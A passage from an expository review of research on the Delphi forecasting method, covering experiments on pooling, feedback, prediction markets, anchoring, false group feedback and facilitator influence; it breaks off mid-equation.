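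Bankers who did well on facts did not consistently do well on forecasts. The rank correlations between fact and forecast scores within the four groups were −0.30, −0.39, 0.36 and −0.15. Groups of five to eleven people are too small to give reliable correlations, but these do not support the usual assumption that almanac questions can stand in for forecasts. The seven-person Delphi group was the most accurate of the four on facts and the least accurate on forecasts, while the reverse was true of the eleven-person group.

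Brockhoff also saw how a meeting can fail to draw on all its members. In the discussion group of ten, two people expressed no opinion all session and went along with the apparent majority when the group voted. A third rarely spoke. Delphi gets a number from everyone, but in this study it took 200 to 240 minutes, compared with 140 to 200 for discussion. Much of the extra time went to typing and waiting for a shared computer.

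### The average of the first answers

To find out what Delphi's later rounds add, researchers have to compare the final answer with a plain average of the same people's first answers. A comparison with a meeting doesn't separate the benefit of pooling answers from the benefit of feedback and revision. The plain average is the most important baseline for a facilitator, who can calculate it after round one without asking the panel for anything more.

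Graefe and Armstrong measured this gain in an experiment with 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania. They formed 44 groups, mostly of four to six people, and assigned 11 to each of four methods. Some groups met face to face and agreed on an answer, and others used Delphi. Members of nominal groups answered alone, talked, then answered alone again. The rest traded in a prediction market, where a contract's price serves as the group's estimate.

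Every group estimated the same ten percentages and was given an earlier figure for each. For example, the students were told that 4.1 percent of Americans were 65 or older in 1900 and had to estimate the share in 2000. The Delphi groups had two rounds. Between rounds, each member saw everyone's estimates, confidence ranges and comments, along with the mean, median and standard deviation. The table gives the results in percentage points.

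| Method | Average error | Gain over individuals' first answers | Gain over the average of first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 3.60 | 0.54 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 3.10 | 0.41 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 3.05 | 0.17 |
| Face-to-face meetings | 7.21 | – | – |

There are no figures for the meetings' gains because their members gave no separate estimates beforehand, and the gains for markets are based on only six of the 11 groups. The differences in average error among the four methods were not statistically significant. Delphi's error was 22 percent lower than that of the meetings, but an experiment with 11 groups per method could easily fail to detect a real difference of that size.

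Most of Delphi's benefit came from pooling. Its answers were 3.60 points closer to the truth than a typical individual's first answer, and averaging the first answers would have achieved about 3.06 of those points. The comments, the statistics and the second round together removed another 0.54 points, or about 9 percent of the error that remained after averaging. Delphi was the only method whose gain over averaging was statistically significant.

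Two-thirds of this small gain came from one question, on motor vehicle production. On the other nine questions, the gain averaged only 0.20 points. Graefe and Armstrong also used the mean for the first answers but the median for the second-round answers, so some of the improvement could have come from changing the statistic, which a facilitator can do without a second round.

Sniezek found a similarly small gain over the average in a sales forecasting experiment, which *Improving deliberation* dates to 1989. Undergraduates in groups of five received 14 months of sales figures for a campus general store and predicted the next month's. Everyone made a separate estimate before each group used one of four methods. Sniezek then compared the groups' final error with that of the average first estimate.

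| Method | What the group did | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Chose its best member by discussion and submitted that person's estimate | 7.5% |
| Delphi | Gave anonymous estimates in rounds until the members agreed | 2.3% |
| Dialectic | Discussed reasons why sales might be above or below the average, then settled on a figure | 1.3% |
| Consensus | Talked until the members agreed | 0.8% |

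The success of the dictator method counts against Dalkey's assumption that nobody can tell which experts know more. These students could tell to some extent, perhaps because they had just heard one another discuss the same sales figures. But the chosen members then moved their estimates towards the group average, and their error ended up 8.5 percent higher than before the discussion. The groups would have done better to use the chosen member's original estimate.

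Sniezek warned that the results might not generalise, because the groups were small and the experiment covered only one kind of forecast. The Delphi groups also had to continue until they agreed, which Dalkey never required. The gap between 2.3 and 0.8 percent is therefore a poor reason to prefer Delphi to an ordinary discussion.

### Talking, then answering alone

Nominal groups provide a test of Dalkey's claim that discussion does harm. Van de Ven and Delbecq developed the nominal group method at about the time of the RAND experiments. Members write down their answers in silence, present them to the group and discuss them, usually with a leader who keeps the discussion on the subject. They then answer again in private, and a formula combines the final answers, as in Delphi. But members know who gave which estimate, and they argue about the estimates in person. If anonymity and written feedback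 were essential, nominal groups should do worse than Delphi.

The three early experiments that Seaver reviewed found no sign of this. In the first, which Gustafson and three colleagues published in 1973, groups of four saw a person's height and gave the odds that it belonged to a man rather than a woman. Nominal groups were the most accurate and Delphi groups the least, though the Delphi members worked in the same room, which is unusual for the method.

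Another set of groups in that experiment also talked and then answered in private. They differed from the nominal groups only in that their members made no estimate before the discussion, yet they did slightly worse than people who had no contact at all. This suggests that talking helps when people have already committed to a number, although the evidence is from one small experiment.

How far the nominal groups beat the Delphi groups depends on whether their answers are compared as odds or as probabilities. On one question the true odds were 1.8 to 1. The nominal groups gave about 9.55 to 1 and the Delphi groups about 19.05 to 1, so Delphi looks twice as bad. As probabilities, the two answers are 0.91 and 0.95 and the truth is 0.64, so both methods were badly wrong by nearly the same amount.

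In Gough's 1975 experiment, people gave probabilities for almanac questions, and nominal groups still did best. Groups that had to reach a consensus came second, Delphi third, and people who only reconsidered their answers last. Delphi did better than reconsideration, which is some evidence that feedback does more than give people time to think. In the third experiment, by Fischer, students predicted the first-year grades of ten students at Duke University from their school grades and test scores. Statistical, consensus, Delphi and nominal groups all did about equally well.

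Seaver concluded in 1976 that the nominal method always did at least as well as Delphi and usually did better, but later results were more even. Graefe and Armstrong cite a 1982 study by Boje and Murnighan that found no difference between the methods, and in their own experiment Delphi was slightly ahead. Any general difference in accuracy must be small, so the choice can depend on practical matters, such as whether the experts can travel to a meeting and whether junior members would contradict their superiors there. We can learn little about the problem of rank from these experiments, since most of them used students of equal rank.

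### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts whose value depends on the answer to a question. In Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, if the answer was a percentage, the contract paid out that number. A trader who thought the answer was 12 could expect to profit by buying at a price of 8, and each purchase pushed the price up. The last price was the group's answer. Like Delphi, a market hides who holds which opinion, but it lets people respond to one another continuously and gives them a reason to correct an estimate they think is wrong.

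Before running the experiment, Graefe and Armstrong asked specialists, mainly people with experience of prediction markets, to predict how the methods would rank. The eight who replied collectively put Delphi first and markets second. None expected meetings to beat any other method. In the experiment, markets were only 0.14 points more accurate than meetings on average. Markets were significantly less accurate than meetings on three of the ten questions and not significantly more accurate on any. Delphi was significantly more accurate than meetings on two questions and never significantly less accurate.

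The experiment tested markets under difficult conditions. The traders were beginners who had an hour to learn the software and trade on ten questions, and most markets had only four to six traders. Traders could not explain their trades, so someone with a good reason to expect a higher figure could only buy. Graefe and Armstrong also paid traders for beating the others in their own market, while people using the other methods shared a prize with their group. Differences between Delphi and markets may therefore partly reflect different incentives.

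*Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, however, reports a field experiment in which markets did as well as Delphi on long-term forecasts, and a laboratory experiment in which markets seemed particularly useful when several members had valid information. Students guessing at population statistics have little such information for a market to combine.

In the best-known argument for markets, as with Delphi, much of the apparent superiority comes from comparing a pooled estimate with single ones. Graefe and Armstrong cite a study of 964 opinion polls from five US presidential elections, in which the Iowa Electronic Markets were closer to the result than the individual poll 74 percent of the time. When a later study averaged the polls and adjusted them for their tendency to exaggerate a candidate's lead, the markets' advantage disappeared.

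Students gave nominal groups the best ratings on most questions about the group and its work, usually followed by face-to-face meetings, although Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) had called traditional meetings an inefficient and ineffective way to make forecasts. The students found markets by far the hardest to take part in. But Delphi participants were the most confident in their group's answers, even though they reported the most disagreement, and people in meetings were the least confident. An organisation that needs its staff to accept a forecast may have good reason to let them discuss it, but Graefe and Armstrong knew of no evidence that more satisfied groups are more accurate.

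## Who changes their answer between rounds

Feedback brought the RAND groups much closer together but only slightly closer to the truth. Moving toward the median could not by itself have produced even that slight improvement in the groups' medians, because it leaves the median unchanged. Suppose all five engineers in the invented port study had adopted the first-round median of 14 weeks. The spread would have vanished, but the median would still have been 31 weeks too low. Moving only part of the way would not have changed the median either. An engineer who moves from 6 weeks to 9 is still below it, and one who moves from 50 to 30 is still above it.

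With an odd number of panelists, the median moves only if someone crosses it or the panelist in the middle changes their answer. In the port study, the median rose to 16 weeks because C, who had given the median answer, changed it. Dalkey pointed out in 1969 that a systematic improvement in the median therefore needs "some process beyond simple convergence". To find that process, he compared the students who changed their answers with those who didn't.

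### Holdouts and swingers

For each question, Dalkey called students who kept their first answer "holdouts" and those who changed it "swingers". The same student could be a holdout on a question about African telephones and a swinger on one about women in the Marines. The further an answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it. This likelihood rose almost linearly until an answer was about twice as far from the median as the quartile was, then became erratic, partly because so few answers were that far out. Far more students than Dalkey expected moved exactly to the nearest quartile, so some were apparently aiming for the edge of the range rather than the median.

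Holdouts had mostly started near the median. They also tended to be more accurate in round one than the swingers and the group as a whole. If the swingers then move towards the group's mean while the holdouts stay where they are, the mean shifts towards the holdouts. As long as the swingers don't overshoot, the new mean must be more accurate, because it lies between the old mean and the holdouts' mean. Since the holdouts' mean is closer to the truth than the old mean, every point between them is too.

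In an invented example of this effect, the true value is 100, and the panel's two swingers each move halfway to the median on a logarithmic scale.

| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Swingers | 5, 20 | 14, 28 |
| Holdouts | 40, 80, 160 | 40, 80, 160 |
| Geometric mean | 35 | 46 |
| Median | 40 | 40 |
| Standard deviation of the log answers | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| Log error of the median | 0.92 | 0.92 |
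| Error-to-spread ratio, using the median | 0.77 | 1.09 |

The geometric mean improves from 35 to 46, although the only thing anyone has learned about the question is what the others think. The gain depends entirely on who holds out. If the true value were 10, the swingers would have been the better estimators, and the same changes would have moved the geometric mean from 3.5 to 4.6 times the true value.

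The median stays at 40. Dalkey used geometric means for this analysis because they changed more often than medians, and his model explains only improvements in the mean. It can't explain the 89 medians that improved in the main RAND result, because a median changes only if someone does more than move toward it.

Dalkey also thought the model didn't explain part of the improvement in the mean. Between rounds one and two, the number of cases in which the whole group was more accurate than its holdouts rose from 94 to 125. He called this "inexplicable on the approximate model", reasoning that holdouts who start out ahead of the group must stay ahead if convergence is the only process.

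That reasoning is mistaken. If a group has equal numbers of holdouts and swingers, whose average answers are 100 and 60, the group's average is 80. If the true value is 92, the holdouts' average is off by 8 and the group's by 12. If the swingers then move up to an average of 78, the group's average becomes 89, which is off by 3. Convergence alone has made the group more accurate than its holdouts, because the true value lay between the group's average and theirs. The rise from 94 to 125 therefore doesn't prove that anything else was going on.

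### The pull of the median and the pull of the truth

Dalkey had other evidence for a second process. He sorted the answers by their distance from the median and from the truth, then calculated how far students in each category moved their answers. Distance from the median mattered far more, but among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more. He described this as two forces acting on each student, a strong pull toward the median and a weak pull toward the true answer. He suggested that the first round had left some of the group's information unused, though he couldn't say how feedback brought it out.

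People may be more willing to revise upwards than downwards, which could look like a pull of the truth. Suppose the median is 40 and the true value is 100. Answers of 20 and 80 are both a factor of two from the median, but 20 is much further from the truth. If people who answered 20 revise more than people who answered 80, either explanation could account for it. RAND's almanac medians did drift upwards, whether they had started too low or too high, and most had started too low. To get enough cases, Dalkey had combined answers on opposite sides of the median, assuming they behaved alike, so his plot doesn't separate the two explanations. The short-range predictions of 1969 are better evidence for a pull of the truth, because those medians tended to move towards the true value from either side.

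Students also changed their minds without any feedback. In RAND's 24-hour experiment, more medians moved in the group that hadn't seen the first results than in the control group that had. In this one comparison, feedback made the medians steadier and may have given the changes some direction. Rowe and Wright's 1999 review describes a 1980s experiment in which Frederick Parenté and colleagues separated the effects of iteration and feedback, and credited the improvement to iteration. The evidence that people need to see the group's answer to improve is therefore mixed, although they clearly need to see it to move towards it.

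### A range that narrows too fast

The strong pull of the median can make answers converge too much. Dalkey concluded that this had happened in the second round, because the ratio of average error to spread was higher than in the first. Accuracy had improved, but not in proportion to the loss of spread. The invented panel is an extreme example. Its spread falls by nearly a third in round two, but its median is no more accurate.

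A facilitator who reports the final interquartile range as a measure of uncertainty will therefore make the panel look better informed than it is. The first-round range is safer because the panelists hadn't yet seen one another's answers, but even that was too narrow in the RAND data. Dalkey understood that people like convergence because a narrow range is easier to use, and because a group that has to act on an estimate will accept it more readily if its members' opinions are close. These advantages don't make the estimate more accurate.

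Panelists may also become overconfident. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1982 experiment by Boje and Murnighan in which Delphi groups had three, seven or eleven members. The larger groups were slightly less accurate and more confident. At most seven groups were in each condition, too few to show that size reduces accuracy, but the larger groups' extra confidence didn't come from better answers.

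### Expertise, confidence and dogmatism

Dalkey's model works only if the people who keep their answers are the ones who know more. Researchers have since studied why people keep their answers or change them. The main candidates, listed in the subtitle of Rowe, Wright and McColl's *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (2005), are majority influence, expertise and confidence.

The RAND data fit the model on expertise, since the less accurate students changed their answers more often. But women changed their answers more often than men at every distance from the median, and still did when Dalkey compared men and women of equal accuracy. The difference was much smaller among students with high scores on the Concept Mastery Test, an intelligence test, and he had no good explanation for that. So something besides knowledge affects who changes their answer. This matters because keeping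 an answer increases a panelist's influence on the group's mean, whether the reason is knowledge or stubbornness.

In *Propensity to Change Responses in a Delphi Round as a Function of Dogmatism*, Mulgrave and Ducanis (1975) tested the obvious guess that dogmatic people are less likely to change their answers. They gave 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers, a dogmatism test and then three Delphi rounds. Some questions were outside the students' field, such as the number of farms in the United States, and others were about class sizes and teachers' salaries. The rest asked what Americans' values would be in 1980 and what they should be. Mulgrave and Ducanis counted everyone as a fully qualified expert on the values questions.

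Mulgrave and Ducanis compared the most dogmatic 27 percent of students with the least dogmatic 27 percent. Contrary to their prediction, the dogmatic students changed their answers significantly more often in both later rounds. Mulgrave and Ducanis suggested that dogmatic people look for an authority and accept the group median when no other is available. In round two, the dogmatic students changed less on questions where they counted as experts, which fits this explanation, but the difference was no longer significant in round three. The statistical tests probably overstate the evidence, since they count changed answers and each student gave dozens.

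Whether people changed their answers still depended more on their distance from the group than on their personality. In round two, at least half of the answers outside the interquartile range changed in every category, compared with fewer than a third of those inside it. By round three, no more than about 15 percent of answers changed in any category.

Confidence predicts who will change their answer less reliably than one would expect. Bolger and colleagues trace the idea that confident panelists are more accurate to Dalkey's 1975 chapter, and note that Parenté and Anderson-Parenté took it up in 1987. If it is true, the least confident should change their answers and the group should improve. A 2011 study by Bolger and others supported the first prediction, finding that less confident forecasters of Australian rules football changed their answers more. The 2023 experiment found no such effect.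 Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, asked a class of 21 transport planners to rate the goals of a new road or rail link and found only what they called sketchy evidence of one. RAND's students had already shown how poor individuals can be at judging their own competence, so a panel would not reliably improve even if its less confident members reliably changed their answers.

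### Majorities and arguments

In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright (2011) reviewed the social psychology behind these changes and argued that anonymity leaves two pressures in place. Panelists may want to fit in with the group even when nobody can identify them (normative pressure), and they may assume that the majority knows something they don't (informational pressure). It may not help for the facilitator to share how confident each panelist is, because others can take confidence as a sign of status, and it is a poor sign of expertise.

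It makes sense for panelists to move towards the majority if the majority is usually right, or to defer to confident panelists if confidence goes with knowledge. A panelist who sees only a median can't check whether either condition holds. Written reasons give panelists at least something to evaluate, and Bolger and colleagues expected them to help less accurate panelists move towards more accurate ones rather than the reverse.

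Their 2023 experiment studied this kind of change without assembling hundreds of real groups. They recruited 252 people online and gave each person ten yes-or-no forecasting questions, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Participants answered, gave a reason and stated their confidence. They then saw between 6 and 18 answers from earlier participants, each with a reason, and could revise their own. In every case, two-thirds of the answers they saw disagreed with theirs.

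Participants rarely changed their answers, revising only a little over one in ten even in the condition with the most changes. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed more often. Changes were least common in simulated groups of ten, including the participant, and more common in groups of seven and groups of 13 to 19. Bolger and colleagues had expected the reverse. They guessed that people weigh the arguments when there are few, and count how many people support each answer when there are too many arguments to read, but they hadn't tested this.

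About as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and nothing the researchers measured predicted a gain in accuracy. These similar numbers do not necessarily mean that the truth had no pull, because more answers were right than wrong to begin with. Most participants started out right on eight of the ten questions, and they were evenly split on the other two. If 65 of 100 people start out right and four switch in each direction, 6 percent of the right answers change, compared with 11 percent of the wrong ones.

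So people who were wrong were probably more likely to change their answers than people who were right, as in Dalkey's model. The size of the majority can't explain this, because everyone faced the same two-to-one opposition. In a real panel where most people are right, only those who are wrong would face an opposing majority, so more of the changes should be improvements. The experiment is therefore little help in judging whether ordinary Delphi feedback improves answers. It does suggest the pull of the truth is weak, since so few people changed their answers.

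The yes-or-no format may be partly responsible for that. A student who estimates the number of telephones in Africa can move slightly towards the median, but a participant who has said "yes" can only keep that answer or switch to "no". Still, *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports substantial social influence in a multiple-choice experiment whose participants saw only a summary of the group's answers. The researchers had paid participants to admit when they didn't know the answer, and those who did so had no opinion to defend.

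Differences in feedback may explain why dogmatic people changed their answers more in 1975, while open-minded people changed theirs more in 2023. The teachers in 1975 saw only the median, the interquartile range and their own previous answer. Someone looking for an authority could follow the group's answer, but nobody had any reasons to assess. The participants in 2023 read reasons, which may matter more to people who are willing to consider that they are wrong. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different tests and different questions.

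### Numbers or reasons

In a 1996 experiment, which their 1999 review includes, Rowe and Wright showed people statistics, reasons, or neither before asking them to answer again. Those who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. We would expect this pattern if people who see numbers mainly move towards the middle, while people who see reasons have something to think about.

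The RAND experiment on reasons found no such benefit, but its students had few good reasons to offer. The quality of the reasons may matter less for persuasion than for accuracy. Bolger and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Von Swol and Sniezek in which people were much more likely to accept advice that came with reasons, and written reasons worked better than reasons given in person. In Bolger and colleagues' own experiment, one question stood out because changes for the worse far outnumbered changes for the better. A persuasive argument can be wrong, especially about an event that could easily go either way.

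Rowe, Wright and Bolger complained in 1991 that the usual feedback contained too little for a group to learn from. Later evidence partly supports them. A facilitator who wants an accurate answer should pass on panelists' reasons when the panelists know relevant facts, and should not judge the feedback by how much the answers converge.

The transport planners could explain their ratings, but the rounds went so fast that few did, and the feedback was mostly bar charts of the group's scores. The people who conformed most to the majority were the least satisfied and said they had learned little from the feedback. Scheibe and colleagues worried that anonymity may have encouraged people to give in "but only on paper" and return to their original views afterwards.

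### When to stop

Many facilitators stop when the panel agrees closely enough, for example when the interquartile range is no more than two points on a ten-point scale. This rule can end the process too early, because a panel may meet the threshold while its answers are still moving. It can also prolong the process needlessly. If ten people rate a goal 2 and eleven rate it 8, more rounds won't produce agreement unless someone gives in, and continuing only adds pressure to do so.

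Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer proposed stopping when the distribution of answers stops changing, whatever its shape. A lasting split then counts as a result. Let cₖ be the number of panelists who give rating k in one round, cₖ′ the number who give it in the next, and n the size of the panel. Their measure is

change = Σ|cₖ′ − cₖ| / 2n.

The sum of the differences is divided by two because a panelist who changes answers lowers one count and raises another. For one of the planners' nine goals, the differences between rounds one and two added up to 12, a net change of 6 people out of 21, or 29 percent. Between rounds two and three they added up to 4, a net change of 2 people, or just under 10 percent.

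Some answers always change between rounds, so the rule needs a threshold. Scheibe and colleagues looked at the people whose ratings were already at the most common value and so had no reason to move towards the group. About 15 percent of them changed their ratings between rounds anyway. Scheibe's team treated this as background noise and called a distribution stable when it changed by less than that. Eight of the nine goals were stable by the third round. For the other goal, about the appearance of the new link, the change had grown from 24 to 33 percent.

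The threshold has no statistical theory behind it, as Scheibe and colleagues acknowledged, and its effect depends on the size of the panel. In a panel of 21, it allows a net change of three people. In a panel of five, one person is 20 percent, so the panel counts as stable only if the distribution doesn't change. The measure also doesn't reflect how far people move or changes that cancel out. If one planner goes from 3 to 7 and another from 7 to 3, it shows no change. Scheibe and colleagues accepted this because they cared about the opinion of the group rather than those of individual members. For numerical estimates, the facilitator would have to sort the answers into intervals first, and wider intervals make a panel look more stable.

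Stability still has the advantage of not rewarding a panel for giving in, and it lets the panel's answers determine the number of rounds. In *The Delphi Technique* (1986), a study that ran groups through six rounds, answers became stable after the fourth, one round later than most of the planners had aimed for. But stable answers can be wrong, and later answers can be worse than earlier ones, as they were when Brockhoff's bankers answered factual questions.

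## Anchoring and dominant individuals

A number that panelists see along the way can pull them toward a wrong answer, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects, having rigged it to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent among subjects who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65.

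A Delphi study has three possible anchors: a panelist's own first answer, the median that the facilitator sends back, and any numbers printed in the questionnaire. Most of the direct experiments on Delphi panels concern the median. The best evidence on the other two comes from research on individuals.

### Sticking to a first answer

In a judge-adviser experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's and then makes a final one. Bolger argued in 2023 that these experiments and Delphi share a research question, though the subjects usually hear from one or two advisers rather than a panel. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger reported in 2000 that people give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. Across the literature, people typically move about 30 percent of the way to the advice. One likely reason is that they know why they chose their own number but can only guess at the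 adviser's reasons.

This stubbornness reduces the accuracy of individual estimates more than that of the group's mean. Suppose five panelists make independent, unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 1. If each moves 30 percent of the way to the group's mean, the typical individual error falls to 0.77. If they all adopted the mean, it would fall to 0.45. The error of the mean is 0.45 in both cases, because the mean doesn't change when everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards it.

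People who move towards a group average tend to get closer to the truth even if the average doesn't, so it is easy to mistake individual improvement for group improvement. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016), people in groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds. The median participant's error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8, on a scale of 0 to 100.

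Committing to a number first may help, as Gustafson's experiment with nominal groups suggested. It does harm when a panelist then learns something new and revises too little. In the invented port study, the other four panelists moved by three weeks at most after reading E's point about the cranes. They may have been anchored, or they may have had good reasons to doubt E. An ordinary Delphi study can't show which explanation is right, because everyone gives a number before reading any reasons.

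### Numbers in the questionnaire

A response scale can be an anchor too. Scheibe and colleagues cite an experiment by Ostrom and Upshaw in which people played judges and sentenced imaginary criminals. Those who considered themselves relatively harsh gave sentences averaging 4 years on a scale from 1 to 5 years, and 21 years on a scale from 1 to 25. Both averages are about four-fifths of the way up the scale. They apparently knew how harsh they wanted to be and used the scale to work out what that meant in years.

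Many Delphi questionnaires have the same feature, although these participants weren't Delphi panelists. A facilitator who offers a list of date ranges ending in "after 2050" suggests to the panel which dates are reasonable. Scheibe's team avoided the problem by asking for priorities on an abstract nine-point scale. Such a scale works for priorities, but not for estimating when a port will reopen, which requires a unit such as weeks.

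Printed numbers can also help a panel. RAND's groups improved far more after receiving one relevant fact, often a number, than after ordinary feedback. Graefe and Armstrong gave all their groups an earlier figure for each quantity, which probably saved the students from some wild guesses. It may also have pulled every group towards the old figure, but comparing the four methods wouldn't reveal this because all the groups had the same anchor. A facilitator can check for such a pull by giving half the panel a different scale or example and comparing the two halves' first-round medians.

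### False medians

A panelist who moves towards the panel's true median may be anchored by it, or may be sensibly using what it reflects of the other panelists' knowledge. To separate these explanations, several researchers have given panelists a false summary, which doesn't contain that knowledge. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) cites three such studies, and in all of them the panel's average moved towards the false feedback.

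In 1971, Cyphert and Gant ran an early experiment in which a panel rated a statement below average, received false feedback about it and then rated it above average. According to Hsu and Sandford's *The Delphi Technique* (2007), Cyphert and Gant concluded that Delphi could "be used to mold opinion as well as to collect" data.

Scheibe and colleagues also tested whether opinions move back after false feedback. They altered the distribution of first-round ratings for one of the transport planners' nine goals, keeping operating and construction costs down, so that the group seemed to care much less about costs than it did. They chose this goal because the planners appeared to agree on it and would probably be surprised by the false result. They sent back no written comments, so the planners saw only the false chart and its mean.

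Many of the planners lowered their ratings, rather than ignoring the chart or exaggerating their ratings to pull the group back up. Between the first two rounds, the distribution for this goal changed by a net 8 people out of 21, the largest change for any goal. The facilitators then sent back the true second-round ratings, and by round three the distribution looked much as it had at the start. A small downward shift remained through round four.

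Scheibe's team interpreted that shift as a lasting effect of the false chart, but their figures don't support this very well. The mean for the cost goal ended about 0.3 points below where it started. Over the same rounds, the means of two goals with honest feedback moved by 0.6 and 0.9 points, so a shift of 0.3 could easily be ordinary drift.

The planners may have been following the feedback both times, since the true second-round chart showed higher ratings than the false one. The recovery therefore doesn't show that they returned to their private convictions. A 1977 experiment with US Air Force officers studying for business degrees suggests what happens when the deception continues. Two groups of thirty officers each answered thirty factual questions. The first group got false statistics on fifteen of them and the second group on the other fifteen, so each group served as a control for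 the other. The officers' answers moved towards the false statistics, and moved further with extra rounds. False statistics also shifted answers to questions about values.

Expertise gives little protection against misleading group feedback. Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes. They had ample training to reach reasonable answers by themselves, but most moved towards a deceptive group response, and the effect grew over the rounds. Their confidence mostly rose as well, whereas the officers in the 1977 study became less confident when their feedback was false. A change in confidence therefore doesn't reliably show whether feedback is false.

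These experiments measure trust as well as anchoring. The wheel of fortune was obviously irrelevant, but a panelist who believes that a group of mathematicians got a different area has a good reason to reconsider. Tolon considered the moves unwarranted, and they were, given what the experimenter knew, but the panelists didn't know that the feedback was false. The results do show that panelists can't reliably detect a false median, so an honest facilitator's typing error could mislead them as much as a lie. A simple safeguard is to circulate the full list of anonymous answers, so that panelists can find their own and recalculate the median.

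### What anonymity hides

There is little direct evidence that anonymity makes estimates more accurate. In most comparisons of Delphi with meetings, the two methods also differ in other ways, including whether people talk and how they reach a final answer. The comparison with the nominal groups comes closest to a test of anonymity. Their members were not anonymous, and they did about as well as Delphi groups.

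OBrien reviewed 19 studies from 1936 to 1974 that compared anonymous questionnaires with signed ones. Thirteen found no difference in the answers, and most of the other six concluded that the difference had little practical importance. These results have little bearing on dominant individuals, though OBrien took them as evidence against Delphi's reliance on anonymity. Signing a questionnaire identifies the respondent to the researcher, and a Delphi facilitator usually knows who the panelists are anyway. Anonymity in Delphi is meant to change how the other panelists react to an answer.

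A better case comes from California's Department of Corrections, where counsellors and psychologists recommended sentences to the courts. Usually, six to eight of them met, heard two colleagues present a case and voted aloud. Van Gigch and Hommes, whose study OBrien describes, saw differences in status and even tone of voice affect these meetings, and reported that Delphi removed such effects. But most of the Delphi panels agreed after a single round, and where members' opinions were fixed, more rounds could not improve them. Van Gigch and Hommes recommended a modified meeting instead. There was no correct sentence to compare the recommendations with, so the study can't show whether removing the effects of status improved them.

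Anonymity probably hides panelists' rank and eloquence. But panelists can influence each other in other ways, and a facilitator has to allow some of these to get their reasons.

*Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013) combined experiments with simulations and found that opinions tended to gather around either a highly confident individual or a cluster of people who already gave similar answers. Both effects can occur even when participants are anonymous. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* (2021) cites earlier work in which seeing other people's confidence led participants to change their predictions for the worse. Encel, Marstrand and Page, whom OBrien quotes, worried that if a Delphi study gave extra weight to panelists with high self-ratings, a forceful panelist could dominate the questionnaire much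 as they would dominate a committee.

A cluster of estimates is most misleading when the panelists behind it share a source. If six of ten panelists have read the same consultant's report, the median may be little more than the consultant's figure, and the other four will see it as the panel's view. Anonymity makes this harder to spot, because in an open meeting someone might notice that the six all work for one company.

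Panelists may also recognise each other. On the port panel, a note about how long cranes take to build would identify E if only one of the five engineers had ever ordered a crane. Scheibe's team studied classmates who answered in the same room. Beforehand, the team asked them how well they knew the others and how far they thought the class shared their ideas. Those who thought the class shared their ideas more changed their ratings more in the second round. How well they knew the others had no significant effect. With 21 people and many correlations, one significant result could be due to chance.

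### The facilitator as the dominant individual

The facilitator has more influence than any panelist could have in a meeting, because everything the panelists learn from one another passes through the facilitator. Dalkey and Helmer admitted in their 1963 account of the bombing study that "some 'leading' by the experimenters inevitably resulted" from their choice of what to pass on.

The psychologist Harold Sackman made a much harsher accusation in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a critique that RAND itself published. He listed "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus" among Delphi's faults. The false-feedback experiments support part of this charge, since they show that a facilitator could manufacture agreement, but not that facilitators generally do. Sackman looked at about 150 Delphi studies but didn't test how their panels would have answered with different feedback.

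A facilitator can also steer a panel without falsifying anything. On the port panel, the first-round median was 14 weeks and the mean was 20. Both summaries are accurate, but a facilitator who reported the mean would give most of the panel a higher number to move towards. RAND did something like this by accident when it showed averages instead of medians to one group.

The amount of detail in the summary may matter less than its content. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) compared groups shown all of other people's estimates with groups shown only an average, and found that accuracy improved by comparable amounts in both. *A randomized trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies* (MacLennan, Kirkham and Williamson, 2017) found no evidence of a difference between three kinds of honest feedback, though the panel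 agreed closely from the start and had little reason to change their answers.

### Two experiments on social influence

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Jan Lorenz and three colleagues (2011) used an experiment to warn about even the mildest feedback. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, to estimate quantities such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Each student answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates, depending on the question. The Rough Type blog post attacked this experiment's use of the geometric mean.

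When the students saw other people's answers, their own became less diverse, but the group's error didn't improve. The true value also tended to be near the edge of the range of answers or outside it, so an outsider who relied on that range would be misled. The students nevertheless became more confident. All this happened without names, speeches or leaders, so anonymity alone can't prevent these effects.

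Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They put more than a thousand people into online groups and controlled who saw whose estimates. In some groups, everyone saw the average of four other people's answers, and each person's answer reached the same number of others. The average estimate in these groups became more accurate over three rounds. In other groups, everyone saw one central person's answer. The group average then moved towards that answer, which usually made the average less accurate unless it happened to move towards the correct answer.

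A little algebra shows how the two results fit together. Let xᵢ be panelist i's first answer, m the mean of the first answers, and sᵢ the share of the distance to m that panelist i moves after seeing it. Then

new mean = m − cov(s, x),

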